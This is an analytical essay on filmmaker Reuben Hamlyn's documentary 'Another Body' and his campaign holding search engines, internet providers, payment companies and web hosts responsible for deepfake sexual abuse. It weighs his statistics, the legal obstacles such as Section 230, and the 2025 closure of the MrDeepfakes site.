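# Reuben Hamlyn on what technology companies owe victims of deepfake abuse

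## Reuben Hamlyn, "Another Body" and the campaign around it

Reuben Hamlyn is a film director and editor from London who lives in New York. He made "Another Body" (2023) with Sophie Compton, a British director and activist. The documentary is about an American engineering student who finds pornographic videos online in which somebody has used AI to put her face on other women's bodies. Hamlyn argues that the men who make such videos are only part of the problem, because search engines, internet providers and other companies help the videos reach an audience. He also argues that sites set up to host them should close.

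A deepfake is an image or video made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do something they did not do. Deepfake abuse is making or sharing sexual deepfakes of a person without their consent. It is a form of image-based sexual abuse, which also includes sharing, or threatening to share, real intimate pictures without the subject's consent.

The videos in Hamlyn's film are face-swaps. To make one, software learns the target's face from photographs and lays it over a performer's face in an existing video, usually ordinary pornography. A nudify tool takes an ordinary photograph of a clothed person and generates a naked body. Nudifying already took far less effort when Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) surveyed the field in *The State of Deepfakes* for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed deepfake detection. One online service required 250 photographs of the target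 and two days of processing for a custom deepfake. DeepNude, an early nudify app, took 30 seconds per picture and worked only on women, because its makers had trained it only on women.

### From a paper on 4chan to a film

Hamlyn traces the film to his degree at King's College London, where he wrote a final paper on 4chan, an anonymous image board popular with the far right. He graduated in 2018 and read about the first deepfake software on Reddit. 4chan users were starting to use it to make sexual images of women, but Hamlyn recalls in King's College London's *We want this film to influence policy* that he did not at first think the story was his to tell. When news coverage arrived about six months later, it was about the threat to democracy. He rang Compton, a friend who had worked on a play about image-based sexual violence, and they soon decided to make a documentary, which became the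 first feature for both. One of Hamlyn's earlier short pieces, "Roger", made for the BFI and BBC Arts, has a similar theme. It follows a worker for a service app who tries to get round the technology and befriend her client, according to the International Documentary Association's *Another Body*.

Hamlyn told Narayanan (2024), in *The UK's Online Safety Act Is Not Enough*, that early reporters focused on a "speculative threat to politics" and ignored that the technology was "purpose-made as a tool for violence against women". He had made a similar complaint a year earlier, when he told Eye For Film that the political fears were "very overblown".

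"Purpose-made" is accurate about deepfakes in the narrow sense, though the deep learning research behind them was not done for making pornography. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user, u/deepfakes, who opened a forum in November 2017 for swapping the faces of female celebrities into pornography. Reddit removed the forum three months later, but volunteers kept improving the code as an open-source project.

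The two political cases that Ajder and colleagues presented as the most serious of their day partly support Hamlyn. In Gabon, opponents declared that a New Year's address by the ailing president was a deepfake, and soldiers cited the video's odd look when they attempted a coup a week after its release. In Malaysia, a minister's supporters said that a sex tape was a deepfake made to ruin him. Analysts found no sign of manipulation in either video, so probably neither was a deepfake. But the suspicion of fakery still helped to cause the coup attempt in Gabon. Hamlyn's point about proportion is therefore stronger than his suggestion that the political worry was unfounded.

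### Taylor's case

The directors, Hamlyn and Compton, spent about three months on 4chan looking for someone whose story they could tell from her perspective, Compton told Dazed. On a specialist's advice, they ran single frames from videos through an image search. One frame led to pages on Pornhub and XVideos that listed a student's full name, home town and school. They consulted survivors and a lawyer before writing to her, because they might be the first to tell her about the pages.

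She had already known for about two weeks. She appears in the film under the pseudonym Taylor Klein. Screen Daily's *Eye-opening doc about the growing threat of online deepfake pornography* dates her discovery to 2020. A friend had sent her an apologetic Facebook message with a Pornhub link, and she wondered at first whether someone had hacked the friend's account, according to Gizmodo. Strangers who had seen the page were also writing to her. Hamlyn told Eye For Film that one commenter suspected a deepfake, while everyone else thought the videos were real and assumed she was advertising herself. Because the humiliating fakes were accompanied by her personal details, strangers could also find her at home.

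According to Hamlyn, the police at first did not understand deepfake abuse, then blamed her, and finally told her that the perpetrator "had a right to do this act" because no law forbade it. He told Mullen in *Another Body Shows the Darker Side of Deepfakes and AI* that a detective eventually took the case, but only because her father had a friend whose cousin worked for the state police, and that even then the help was poor. This is one side of the story, since the directors wanted a film led by survivors and left the police out. They did obtain a recording of her first call and the police report, which Hamlyn found "apathetic and lazy".

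The officers were nonetheless right about the law. Taylor lived in Connecticut, which had no law against making sexual deepfakes of an adult. Forty-eight states had laws against "revenge porn" by then, but most applied only to real images of the victim's own body, and the deepfakes showed Taylor's face on a body that wasn't hers. As late as March 2024, only about a dozen states had laws that covered deepfakes, the lawyer Carrie Goldberg said at a conference reported on by Williams (2024) in *AI Experts, Officials, and Survivors Talk Policy Solutions*.

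The law on images of children did not have this gap, so people told survivors to go through their deepfakes frame by frame, Hamlyn said, in case the maker had used a photograph from before they turned 18. A federal law with criminal penalties, the Take It Down Act, came only in May 2025.

A lawsuit against the website would have run into Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Victims can still sue the user who uploads a video, but usually not the site that hosts it, and a judge can dismiss a case against the site early. Techdirt's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Goes To Washington DC, Gets Section 230 Completely Backwards* (2026), a defence of the law, puts the cost of ending a vexatious suit at $100,000 to $200,000 with Section 230, and at $5 million or more if the company has to win on free-speech grounds instead. On that view, the law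 mostly protects small sites, since Google and Meta can afford either amount. But Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who spoke at the same conference as Goldberg, argues that a company nobody can sue has little financial reason to act.

So Taylor had no crime to report and little prospect of a claim against Pornhub. Nor did she know who had made the videos.

She found out through another student. Hamlyn and Compton had come across deepfakes of "Julia", noticed that she went to the same university as Taylor, and interviewed the two women separately without introducing them. Then Julia's boyfriend mentioned the deepfakes in a group chat. Compton told Martin (2023), in *SXSW 2023*, that Taylor thought he meant hers, then learned that he meant Julia's. According to Hamlyn, the two had been the only women among fifty people on their engineering course. They compared notes and found eight more students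 who had been targeted in the same way. The culprit therefore had to know all of them, and according to Apple TV's *Another Body*, the only person who did was a former close friend whom the film calls Mike. They came to think he had done it in revenge after they both stopped giving him emotional support.

That is an inference from overlapping acquaintances. It is a good one, since the overlap among ten women's acquaintances leaves few candidates, but it is not a confession or a verdict. Compton said in late 2023 that lawyers found the evidence extremely compelling and that Gibi, a YouTuber whom Mike had also allegedly targeted, was pursuing a legal case based on it. Taylor did not want to face the police again.

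Her case is also unusual, as Compton admits. Most victims never identify the person responsible. Mike gave himself away by the scale of what he did, and someone who had made one video of one woman would probably have stayed hidden.

### The film's own deepfakes

"Another Body" replaces Taylor's face with a deepfake. Hamlyn told Mullen that the directors had planned this from the beginning. The few survivors who had spoken publicly had received a great deal of abuse for it, and 4chan was known for mob harassment. Blurring Taylor's face would also have concealed her identity, but it would have hidden her expressions.

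Taylor filmed herself in video diaries whenever she chose. A deepfake artist, Fernando Sánchez Liste, then laid an actor's face over hers, which the crew called a "face veil". The facial movements on screen are still Taylor's own. Compton said they changed only identifying details, and that most of the messages on screen are the originals with new names.

The film's use of a deepfake is technically close to what Mike did. Hamlyn responds in Dazed that the technology "isn't intrinsically evil" and that the difference lies in consent and disclosure: the subject agrees, the actor who lends a face agrees, and the audience knows. The film easily meets the first two conditions. It departs slightly from the third, because it lets viewers believe the false face is real for a while before revealing it. The delay demonstrates Hamlyn's point about how easily a good deepfake passes as real, but it also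 briefly deceives the people he says should be told.

### Where the 96 per cent comes from

In March 2023 Hamlyn said that 90 per cent of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography of women, and that autumn he said 96 per cent. The higher figure comes from Deeptrace in 2019. The lower one looks like a rough approximation of it, and also appears in GirlTalkHQ's *A Dive Into The Danger Of Deepfakes, In New Documentary 'Another Body'*, which credits the film's producers.

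Deeptrace counted deepfake videos in June and July of that year. Its researchers used Google and links on deepfake forums to find websites whose main purpose is to host or trade non-consensual sexual images, and counted 13,254 videos there. They found 802 more by searching for the word "deepfake" on the ten busiest mainstream pornography sites. They looked for non-pornographic deepfakes on YouTube and three smaller video sites. On YouTube they checked only channels devoted to deepfakes, because a keyword search also brought up videos *about* deepfakes. They counted 14,678 videos in total, of which 14,056, or 96 per cent, were pornographic.

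The figure is therefore a share of the deepfake videos that a diligent searcher could find in the summer of 2019. It could be too high or too low, because the count would have missed both a face-swap joke on an ordinary YouTube channel and a video like Taylor's, if it was on Pornhub under her name and not labelled a deepfake. The researchers also did not check consent for each video, though on sites full of celebrity face-swaps it is reasonable to assume that the people shown had not consented.

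The study found that 99 per cent of the people in the pornographic videos were entertainers, mostly actresses and singers, whereas the film follows an engineering student from Connecticut. But the 99 per cent figure cannot show how rare private victims like her were. The researchers identified professions by matching names against Wikidata, a public database that covers well-known people, so they would have missed nearly all private individuals.

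Dedicated sites held 94 per cent of the pornographic deepfakes that Deeptrace found. People quote this number from the study much less, but it matters more for Hamlyn's argument. If it was even roughly right, closing a handful of websites would have removed most of the pornographic deepfakes then on public view.

Newer figures disagree. Narayanan cites a 2023 report by Home Security Heroes that put the pornographic share of deepfake videos at 98 per cent and the growth in their number since 2019 at 550 per cent, which implies a total of about 95,000. The campaign that grew up with Hamlyn's film counted 276,149 sexual deepfakes in January 2024, with 4.2 billion views, a figure repeated in the Joyful Heart Foundation's *Image Based Abuse*. The two totals are close in time but differ by a factor of nearly three, probably because they were counted in different ways. The film's producers had also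 passed on a forecast of more than 5.2 million deepfakes for 2024, which is far higher than either count.

More recent work has counted tools instead. According to NO MORE's *Artificial Intelligence and the New Landscape of Abuse*, the Oxford Internet Institute found around 35,000 publicly downloadable deepfake generators, many of them built to make non-consensual images. Counting tools is probably the better measure now, since a nudify tool can produce images that never reach a public website. But it doesn't show what share of deepfakes are non-consensual, and the 96 per cent figure should be read as applying only to 2019.

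### #MyImageMyChoice

Accounts of who founded the campaign differ. In an early petition, My Image My Choice's *#MyImageMyChoice! Change laws on sharing private images without consent*, two survivors called Ellesha and Ruby write that they set it up. Kent (2024), in *We Need A Digital #MeToo*, credits Compton with creating it, and Williams calls her a co-founder of the foundation that now carries the name. Dazed describes Compton and Hamlyn as leading it together. These accounts can all be roughly true of a coalition in which survivors were the public face and film-makers did much of the organising. Based on these accounts, Hamlyn appears to be a co-leader, and Compton has the stronger claim to be a founder.

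The campaign began with real images rather than deepfakes. Ellesha's former partner had uploaded real videos of her to Pornhub, and the police dropped the case because she could not prove that he meant to cause distress. Ruby was one of about thirty women from the same town who found their private pictures on a forum. The campaign's petition asked Parliament to change the law of England and Wales to treat image-based sexual abuse as a sexual offence, drop the need to prove a motive, and cover threats and fake images. It also asked for anonymity and legal aid for victims. The campaign gave survivors' testimony to the Law Commission, which reviews the law there and recommends reforms. It later gave testimony to the World Economic Forum and to a White House task force on online harassment, which Taylor addresses in the film.

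Elizabeth Woodward, the film's producer, ran the campaign alongside the production. She had produced "The Great Hack", about Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, and Compton approached her after a screening in London. Compton has been the campaign's main public voice and opened its international summit on deepfake abuse in March 2024. Hamlyn's role is most visible in the research, the directing and the interviews he gave around the release. A demand in one of the campaign's petitions is therefore not necessarily his, and he and Compton sometimes put things differently.

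By late 2023 the campaign had shifted its focus from criminal law towards companies. Compton told Mullen that Google, Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and internet service providers were "the infrastructure" that kept the sites going. Such companies are intermediaries. They supply services the abuse depends on, such as search, hosting, internet access, payments or app stores, but don't make or publish it themselves. She had hoped that President Biden's executive order on AI that October would deal with deepfakes, but thought it changed little for survivors. The following May, the White House's *A Call to Action to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2024) did address payment processors and app stores by name. By then the campaign had been petitioning for some time against MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites dedicated to deepfake abuse.

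## Hamlyn's case that technology companies enable deepfake abuse

Hamlyn made his fullest case against the companies in November 2023, when Dazed asked him and Compton about the technology industry's part in deepfake abuse. He answered that companies "are enabling the creation, dissemination and distribution" of it. Google sends people to the websites that host the videos, and YouTube, which Google owns, carries tutorials on making deepfakes. He said internet service providers could block the websites but "choose not to".

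These examples follow a video from its making to its audience. Somebody has to learn the software, somebody else has to find the video, and a network has to deliver the page. A company could refuse to help at each step, so Hamlyn treats continuing to provide the service as a decision the company must answer for. That follows only if the company can refuse without unacceptable harm to itself or to everyone else who relies on it. Hamlyn says little about this harm, and most of the objections to his argument focus on it.

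### What Google and YouTube contribute

The evidence is strongest on search. Cecilia D'Anastasio and Davey Alba investigated the role of Google, Microsoft and other suppliers for Bloomberg in August 2023. That October, Wired's *Deepfake Porn Is Out of Control* (2023) reported that an independent researcher had counted at least 244,625 videos on the top 35 deepfake porn websites, and said that Google's and Microsoft's search engines had a problem with such videos. According to Narayanan, Google is the largest source of traffic to deepfake pornography sites.

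With safe-search filters off, NBC News reporters searched Google and other leading search engines for famous women's names together with the word "deepfakes", and for general terms such as "fake nudes". For many of the names, and for the general terms, the first images returned were pornographic deepfakes, NBC Chicago reported in January 2024.

Google could fairly respond to that test by saying that somebody who turns off the filter and types an actress's name followed by "deepfakes" is probably looking for deepfakes. The results of Narayanan's search are harder to defend. She typed "deepfake pornography", with no word for watching or making it, and found that the top three to five results were likely to be sites hosting the abuse. Even the Wikipedia article was usually not among them, let alone news or help for victims. A student writing an essay would have got the same results, and so would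 a woman who had just received a message like the one Taylor's friend sent.

Indicator's *Faked Up 12* reported that MrDeepfakes got 60 per cent of its traffic from unpaid search results in June 2024. That figure overstates what Google could have prevented, since it presumably includes people who already knew the site and searched for it by name. Still, a site this dependent on search is very vulnerable to being removed from results (delisting) or moved lower in them (downranking). Google announced a downranking penalty for such sites at the end of July 2024. A year later, nudify tools were still easy to find through search engines, according to ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*.

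Hamlyn's point about YouTube has less evidence behind it. The closest check came a year after he spoke, when the magazine Glamour looked at Google, Bing and Yahoo, the three most-used search engines in the UK. It reported that all three were showing tutorials on how to make deepfake pornography (Amoakuh, 2024, *UK search engines are now promoting tutorials on how to create deepfake*). That doesn't settle what YouTube was hosting in 2023.

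The example is also in tension with his other views. He was talking about tutorials on how to make "a deepfake", and the same tutorial could help a harasser or an artist like the one who made the face veil for "Another Body". In the same interview he says the technology could be "revolutionary" for documentaries and video journalism. YouTube could remove a video that teaches people to put a classmate into pornography without losing anything Hamlyn values, but removing every face-swapping tutorial would also remove lessons useful to artists and documentary makers.

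### Verizon and the internet providers

Hamlyn's one concrete example of blocking is Verizon, the American telecoms company. He told Dazed that Verizon had blocked MrDeepfakes "for a while" and had since unblocked it. If true, this is his best evidence, because it would show that a very large provider could block the site, once thought it worth doing, and later reversed the decision.

No independent report seems to confirm that Verizon once blocked MrDeepfakes, and neither does the campaign against the site. My Image My Choice's petition, *#BlockMrDeepfakes and the 9500+ websites dedicated to image-based sexual abuse*, lists Verizon among the companies that "could block these sites" and doesn't mention that it ever had. The omission is strange, since an abandoned block would have embarrassed Verizon more than anything else in the petition. Hamlyn may have known of something narrower, such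 as an optional family filter or a security warning that stopped some customers from reaching the site. Without a date or a statement from Verizon, the example is best left out of the argument.

Hamlyn's general claim doesn't depend on it. An internet provider can block a site simply, for instance by refusing to translate its name into the numerical address a browser needs. Federal net neutrality rules once stopped American providers from blocking lawful websites, but those rules lapsed in 2018, so no federal rule prevented such blocking in 2023.

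It is less clear how much a block would achieve. A customer can get round it with a VPN, which routes traffic through another network and hides where it comes from. Hamlyn himself gives VPNs as a reason why the police rarely catch anyone. Committed users would therefore keep their access, but casual visitors might not bother, and a site that depends on advertising or subscriptions needs those visitors.

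He also conflates internet providers with web hosts. He told Mullen that he wanted to ask internet providers "Why are you hosting these websites?" A provider like Verizon mostly connects its customers to websites that other companies host. If one provider blocks a site, only that provider's customers lose access, but if a host withdraws, the site goes offline everywhere until its owners find a replacement. MrDeepfakes shut down in May 2025 because "a critical service provider" had permanently ended its service, according to a homepage notice quoted in WVIA's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). So the companies that supply a site may be a better target than the internet providers that connect viewers to it.

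### A criminal law without many criminals

Hamlyn wants deepfake abuse to be a crime, but he doesn't want perpetrators to go to prison. "I'm against incarceration," he told Mullen, adding that hardly anyone would go to jail anyway because local police forces are so bad. He was no more hopeful about the UK after it made sharing sexual deepfakes an offence. He told Narayanan in 2024 that perpetrators "are smarter than local police forces when it comes to virtual crimes", and that officers can do very little when someone uses a VPN, as the man who targeted Taylor did.

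Hamlyn hopes for mostly indirect benefits from a criminal law. The first is moral. He says people "defer their ethics to whatever the laws of the land are", so makers and viewers tell themselves that a legal video can't be wrong. A law would also make it harder for sites like MrDeepfakes to host the videos and run a viable business. Campaigners could then use the law to press Google to stop directing people to the sites, and could tell internet providers that they were dealing in illegal content.

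The moral benefit is the most doubtful. Hamlyn told Dazed that people on 4chan assume nothing will happen to them when they post, and that most of those doing anything criminal will be using a VPN. If so, they know what the law is and have taken precautions against it. A law that produces few convictions won't frighten them much. It might have more effect on the larger audience who watch and never post, but Hamlyn offers no evidence about them.

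The leverage argument is better, because it works even if no uploader is ever convicted. Even Techdirt, in its defence of Section 230, points out that the law doesn't shield websites from criminal prosecution, and that they take child sexual abuse material "pretty seriously" for that reason. A company with a legal department won't ignore a criminal statute the way an anonymous man on 4chan might. But possessing an image of child abuse is itself a crime, whereas a law against sharing deepfakes of adults may not cover a search engine that links to them. Such a law would give campaigners a strong argument to use with Google, but perhaps no legal claim against it.

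Compton's position is close to his. She supports a criminal law but told Dazed that she has "a lot of reservations" about applying it to individuals, and she doubts that imprisoning men like Mike would solve the problem. Both directors also refuse to make women responsible for avoiding the abuse. Hamlyn told Eye For Film that they did not want to suggest that "the solution to this is to erase your online presence", and the film ends by celebrating women who put themselves online. Since the directors reject prison as the main remedy and do not expect women to leave the internet to stay safe, most of the responsibility falls on companies and the laws that govern them.

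Hamlyn never thought a criminal law would be enough. In March 2023 he also asked for better police training, resources for victims, and legislation that would make it very difficult for platforms to host deepfakes. He wants to shut the sites "whose special purpose is to host non-consensual pornography of women", but he told Eye For Film, "We're not attacking pornography," and called consensual pornography "great".

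### Who named which companies

The directors' list of companies differs from the campaign's, though coverage of the film tends not to distinguish between the two. The table compares Hamlyn's and Compton's interviews with the petition against MrDeepfakes.

| Intermediary | Hamlyn | Compton | The petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | Google | Google | Google |
| Video platforms | YouTube | Not named | Not named |
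| Internet providers | Verizon, and providers in general | Providers in general | Verizon |
| Payment companies | Not named | Visa, Mastercard, PayPal | Visa |
| App stores | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Hamlyn's column has a gap on payments, even though good evidence was already available. NBC's Kat Tenbarge reported in 2023 on the use of Visa and Mastercard to fund the deepfake economy, a story listed in the notes to an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. The newsletter Deepfake Watch describes an NBC investigation of one subscription site that accepted both cards. Customers loaded money into a wallet and used it to subscribe to deepfake makers. The makers did not appear in the site's own search and their links kept changing, so a separate link service directed paying customers to them. Whoever hid these pages probably expected them to be shut down if found.

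The charge of profiting from abuse also fits payment companies best. Hamlyn says that many companies are "extracting from the industry", and the petition accuses Google, Verizon and Visa of profiting. Card companies earn a fee on each purchase, so the accusation is true of them whenever a customer pays for a deepfake by card. A provider like Verizon charges subscribers the same whether or not they visit MrDeepfakes.

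Payment companies can also act fast. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, writes that PayPal and Visa withdrew their services from one app after a report by ABC News. In August 2025, 47 state and territory attorneys general wrote to Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Visa, Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, among others, to press them on deepfakes, according to *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms to Address* (2025), a release by their national association, NAAG. By then, most state attorneys general had officially adopted the position that Compton and Hamlyn had been arguing for in film interviews.

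The table does not include app stores. Narayanan, not Hamlyn, called for action on them in the article that quotes him. Searches found no statement by Hamlyn on app stores or nudify apps, and none on deepfake abuse at all from 2025 or 2026. The published notes for his podcast with Capital G Media (2024) mention the making of the film and how individuals can protect themselves, but not app stores or nudify apps. Extending his argument about search engines and internet providers to nudify apps is a reasonable inference, but he hasn't made it in public.

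### "We're just the platform"

In Compton's paraphrase to Dazed, the companies' defence is that they have no editorial function and are "just the platform". A more serious version of that defence is that most people benefit when the company that carries their traffic or processes their payments serves everyone on the same terms, because they don't want Verizon or Visa deciding which lawful websites may exist. In 2023, campaigners were asking private companies to cut off sexual deepfakes of adults, which were still lawful in most of the United States. A company that agrees to do this once will get similar requests from other groups that want sites cut off.

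Compton replied that the claim of neutrality is "just completely untrue", because companies make editorial decisions "all the time". She is plainly right about search. A search engine has to put something first, and Google has chosen to push some sites down. The petition adds that these companies already have policies on harmful content, and asks why those policies don't cover this abuse. Compton's argument is weaker for internet providers, whose ordinary business is to carry whatever the customer asks for.

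Compton's observation also matters less legally than it might seem. As Techdirt explains, Section 230 protects companies even when they make editorial choices, though many of the law's critics believe that the protection depends on neutrality. Congress wrote the law after a judge ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, was liable for a user's post because it moderated its forums. Congress wanted companies to be able to choose what to carry and what to remove without taking on a publisher's liability. Compton's observation is therefore true, but it shows only that Google is free to remove MrDeepfakes from its results, not that it has to.

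Some lawyers now make arguments that don't depend on who counts as a publisher. Courts have often treated Apple and Google as only distributors of the apps in their stores, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits*. David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, is focusing instead on the cut they take of every in-app purchase. This approach would apply well to Compton's complaint about card companies, but less well to Hamlyn's complaint about search.

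### Lawful speech, and the incentive not to look

The American Civil Liberties Union has warned that broad regulation of deepfakes could hit journalists who report on them and satirists who use them, according to Scientific American's *Tougher AI Policies Could Protect Taylor Swift—And Everyone Else—From Deepfakes*. Hamlyn has a personal stake in this, because a ban on all deepfakes would have outlawed "Another Body". When he told Mullen that "deepfakes needs to be criminalised", he plainly meant sexual deepfakes made without consent.

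Techdirt's example is FOSTA, a 2018 law that narrowed Section 230 to fight sex trafficking. Techdirt says the law destroyed online spaces that sex workers used, suppressed LGBTQ material and made it harder for the police to catch traffickers. This is an advocate's summary, since Techdirt is a committed opponent of such laws, but it is plausible that a company facing a lawsuit it can't cheaply win will remove anything that resembles the problem. Hamlyn distinguishes consensual from non-consensual pornography, but a nervous card company may decide that the cheapest policy is to drop both.

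Liability can also discourage a company from finding out what is on its service. Without Section 230, Techdirt argues, a company would be liable under the First Amendment only for illegal content it actually knew about, and "the best way to avoid having knowledge is not to look". If a safety team studied how many deepfakes its site carried, plaintiffs could use the study as evidence against the company. So a law meant to make companies more careful could lead them to do less research and moderation. Hamlyn does not call for the repeal of Section 230 in these interviews. But legislation that makes it "very difficult" for platforms to host deepfakes would have the same problem unless it specified what companies must do once they learn of one.

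These objections are much weaker against dedicated sites. The name MrDeepfakes makes that site's purpose obvious, and Google can't plead ignorance once campaigners have sent it the address. Removing the site from search results would hide very little lawful speech from the public. The worry about which sites will be next remains, and the best answer to it is a narrow definition based on a site's main purpose. Somebody would still have to apply that definition carefully. The petition's title refers to more than 9,500 websites, and a list that long will contain mistakes unless a person checks each entry and the owner of a wrongly listed site can appeal.

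The objections hold up for mixed sites. Hamlyn says some 4chan threads, such as those for manga and anime fans, are "quite sweet", but that young users can drift from them towards the board for sexual requests or the far-right one. Blocking 4chan would remove all of these. Compton said she would have "major reservations" about shutting such forums down, because horrible forums will always exist and closing them might not achieve much. She would rather Google stopped promoting them and 4chan did more about what happens in its own communities. That is sensible, but it calls for better moderation, which brings difficulties about knowledge and lawful speech. The pages in Taylor's case were also on mixed sites, Pornhub and XVideos, so closing every dedicated site would have left them up.

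## The campaign to block MrDeepfakes and what closed the site

MrDeepfakes opened in February 2018, about a week after Reddit banned the forum that gave deepfakes their name, and many of the forum's members moved there. It was a free video site much like Pornhub, with a discussion forum where visitors could learn to make deepfakes or order one of a particular woman.

Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, collected the site's public pages in October and November 2023. Their main figures measure different things.

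| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 42,986 | Videos on the public site |
| 1,880 | Accounts that had uploaded them |
| 1.5 billion | Views of the videos, not individual viewers |
| 3,803 | People named in the videos' tags (nearly a tenth of videos named nobody) |
| 611,000 | Public forum profiles, whether active or not |
| 830 | Forum threads in which somebody offered to pay for a deepfake |

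MrDeepfakes alone had more than three times as many videos as Deeptrace had found on all dedicated sites in 2019. But its total was only about 18 per cent of the 244,625 videos that Wired's researcher had counted on the top 35 sites a few weeks earlier. If the two counts are comparable, closing the biggest site would have left more than four-fifths of those videos online.

The site's rules allowed deepfakes only of celebrities, defined by follower counts such as 100,000 on Instagram. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 271 fell far below the thresholds. Two uploaders had made more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of whom had little or no social media following. For 29 people, the researchers found no online presence.

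Buyers described the deepfake they wanted in a forum thread and usually received offers within a day. They then mostly negotiated in private, and the researchers found prices in only 58 posts. These ranged from $1 to $1,500 and averaged $87.50. At that average, all 830 paid requests would have brought sellers about $73,000. That is not much for a site with 1.5 billion views, but it excludes orders that began in private messages. The site also sold its own tokens, which visitors could spend on downloads. Nobody outside the site knows what it earned, so My Image My Choice's description of such sites as "thriving businesses" is unproven in this case.

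The forum may have mattered more than the market. More than half of its threads were about tools for making deepfakes, and half of the answered questions had an answer within three and a half hours. Members often trained their deepfakes on Google Colab, which offers free use of powerful processors, until Google banned this in May 2022. They worked out that Google was looking for a popular program called DeepFaceLab, and some got round the ban by copying it under another name. Han and colleagues still think that such bans deter some people by making deepfakes harder to create, though their evidence is anecdotal.

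### What the petition asked for

The #BlockMrDeepfakes petition gathered 58,023 signatures. In it, My Image My Choice wrote that MrDeepfakes got more than 14 million hits a month and was the first Google result for "deepfake porn". The campaign called on governments and companies to block the site and others like it, and named Google, Verizon and Visa as companies that could.

To block MrDeepfakes, Google would delist the site, Verizon would block it on its network and Visa would refuse payments. Visa had little direct influence over the site because visitors could buy its tokens only through a cryptocurrency processor. It had more influence over the people who made the videos. Han and colleagues found that 35 per cent of the video descriptions linked to other websites, and about half of those links led to payment or subscription pages on services such as PayPal, Patreon and OnlyFans.

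The campaign's count of sites rose from over 3,000 to over 9,500, and the petition contains no explanation for the increase. The cause could as easily be a more thorough search as thousands of new sites. The count covers sites for image-based sexual abuse in general, not only deepfakes. The petition's other named example, AnonIB, is a forum where users trade intimate pictures of former partners and classmates, sorted by town, college or school. A law or search penalty aimed only at deepfakes would not cover sites of that kind.

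### Copyright, British law and Google's rankings

For years, victims relied mainly on copyright complaints to get deepfakes out of search results. Section 230 does not shield companies from copyright claims, and a separate US law protects search engines and hosts from those claims only if they promptly remove material after a valid notice. Google therefore had a stronger legal reason to act on a stolen clip than on a sexual deepfake.

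Copyright complaints worked best for victims such as streamers, who own the footage of themselves. A woman usually doesn't own the copyright in a photograph her friend took, and someone else owns the pornographic video her face is added to. Victims also had to complain about each page separately, and uploaders could post the video again elsewhere. Still, the way companies handled these complaints is good evidence for Hamlyn's view that they respond to legal risk.

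British law may have had a larger effect. Since the end of January 2024, sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been an offence in England and Wales under the Online Safety Act. As Hamlyn's campaign had asked, prosecutors do not have to prove that the sharer meant to cause distress. In April 2024 the government announced that it would also criminalise making such deepfakes, and MrDeepfakes reportedly began blocking visitors from the UK within days. Parliament made creating them an offence the following year.

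If fear of the law was the reason, the site gave up its British audience before anyone had prosecuted the people who ran it, which would fit Hamlyn's argument well. But the owners apparently never explained the decision, and British users could still reach the site with a VPN.

Google followed at the end of July. Williams (2024) reports in *Big Tech May (Finally) Be Taking Explicit Deepfakes Seriously* that besides downranking deepfake sites, Google made it easier for victims to request the removal of pages from search results. When somebody searched for deepfakes of a named person, Google would also try to show news articles and other non-explicit pages instead.

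Williams found that the changes seemed to work for Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson, but deepfakes of less famous influencers still appeared in the first three pages of results. This is a serious weakness, because Google promised to show other content only "when it's available", and there are no news articles about most victims.

Google also did not take two stronger measures. It moved dedicated sites down the results but did not delist them all, and it did not adopt StopNCII, a system that Meta, TikTok, Reddit and Pornhub were using to recognise images that victims had already reported. Former Google employees had told Wired that managers repeatedly refused to use it. According to a letter quoted in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), searches that named nobody, such as "deepfake porn", still produced direct links to the abuse and no warning labels.

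MrDeepfakes stayed open for another nine months. The downranking may have cost it visitors, but it did not close the site.

### The closure

The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. A week later, visitors to MrDeepfakes found only the notice about the lost service provider. According to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, the notice also said that "data loss has made it impossible to continue operation" and that the site would not relaunch. 404 Media did not know which company had withdrawn, or why.

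The provider was probably a company that stored the site's files, such as a web host. The best evidence is the mention of data loss, since a site doesn't lose its videos when Visa stops taking payments or Google stops linking to it. The data loss also makes the closure look partly accidental, because with a good backup the owners could have looked for another host. Han and colleagues note that some hosts specialise in customers whom others reject.

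The timing suggests the Act may have frightened the provider. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, note that AI companies and service providers began changing their policies before the Act became law, but describe the link between the Act and the closure as "not confirmed". President Trump did not sign the bill until 19 May, and platforms then had a year to prepare for its removal rules.

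Journalists were also investigating the site's operator. Der Spiegel had reported in January that it could identify him as a man in Toronto. CBC News, Bellingcat and the Danish outlets Politiken and Tjekdet then ran a joint investigation. 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* recounts that their reporters confronted a man at work and in his car. The outlets published on 7 May, two days after the notice was reported. Bellingcat (2025) thought the closure "seems related to our investigation", because it came soon after the reporters had asked him for comment.

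If Bellingcat is right, the operator may have closed the site himself and blamed a supplier. The only direct evidence that a provider withdrew is a notice from the people who ran MrDeepfakes, and they had reasons not to admit that reporters had found them.

Tubefilter (2026) credits the closure to a different journalist, Laurie Segall, who spent years pursuing the operator and released a series about it in May 2026. Prime Sky Media's *Reporter spent years tracking down man* (2026) reports that Segall herself attributes the closure to a service provider's withdrawal. It also reports that by June 2026 the operator had faced no legal consequences and had not answered the allegations. Danish and Dutch politicians have called for his extradition, according to Wikipedia.

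There is no evidence that the petition closed the site. The campaign named Google, Verizon and Visa, none of which is likely to have been storing the videos. The campaign probably helped make MrDeepfakes notorious, which may have made a supplier more nervous or a reporter more interested, but nobody has shown either effect.

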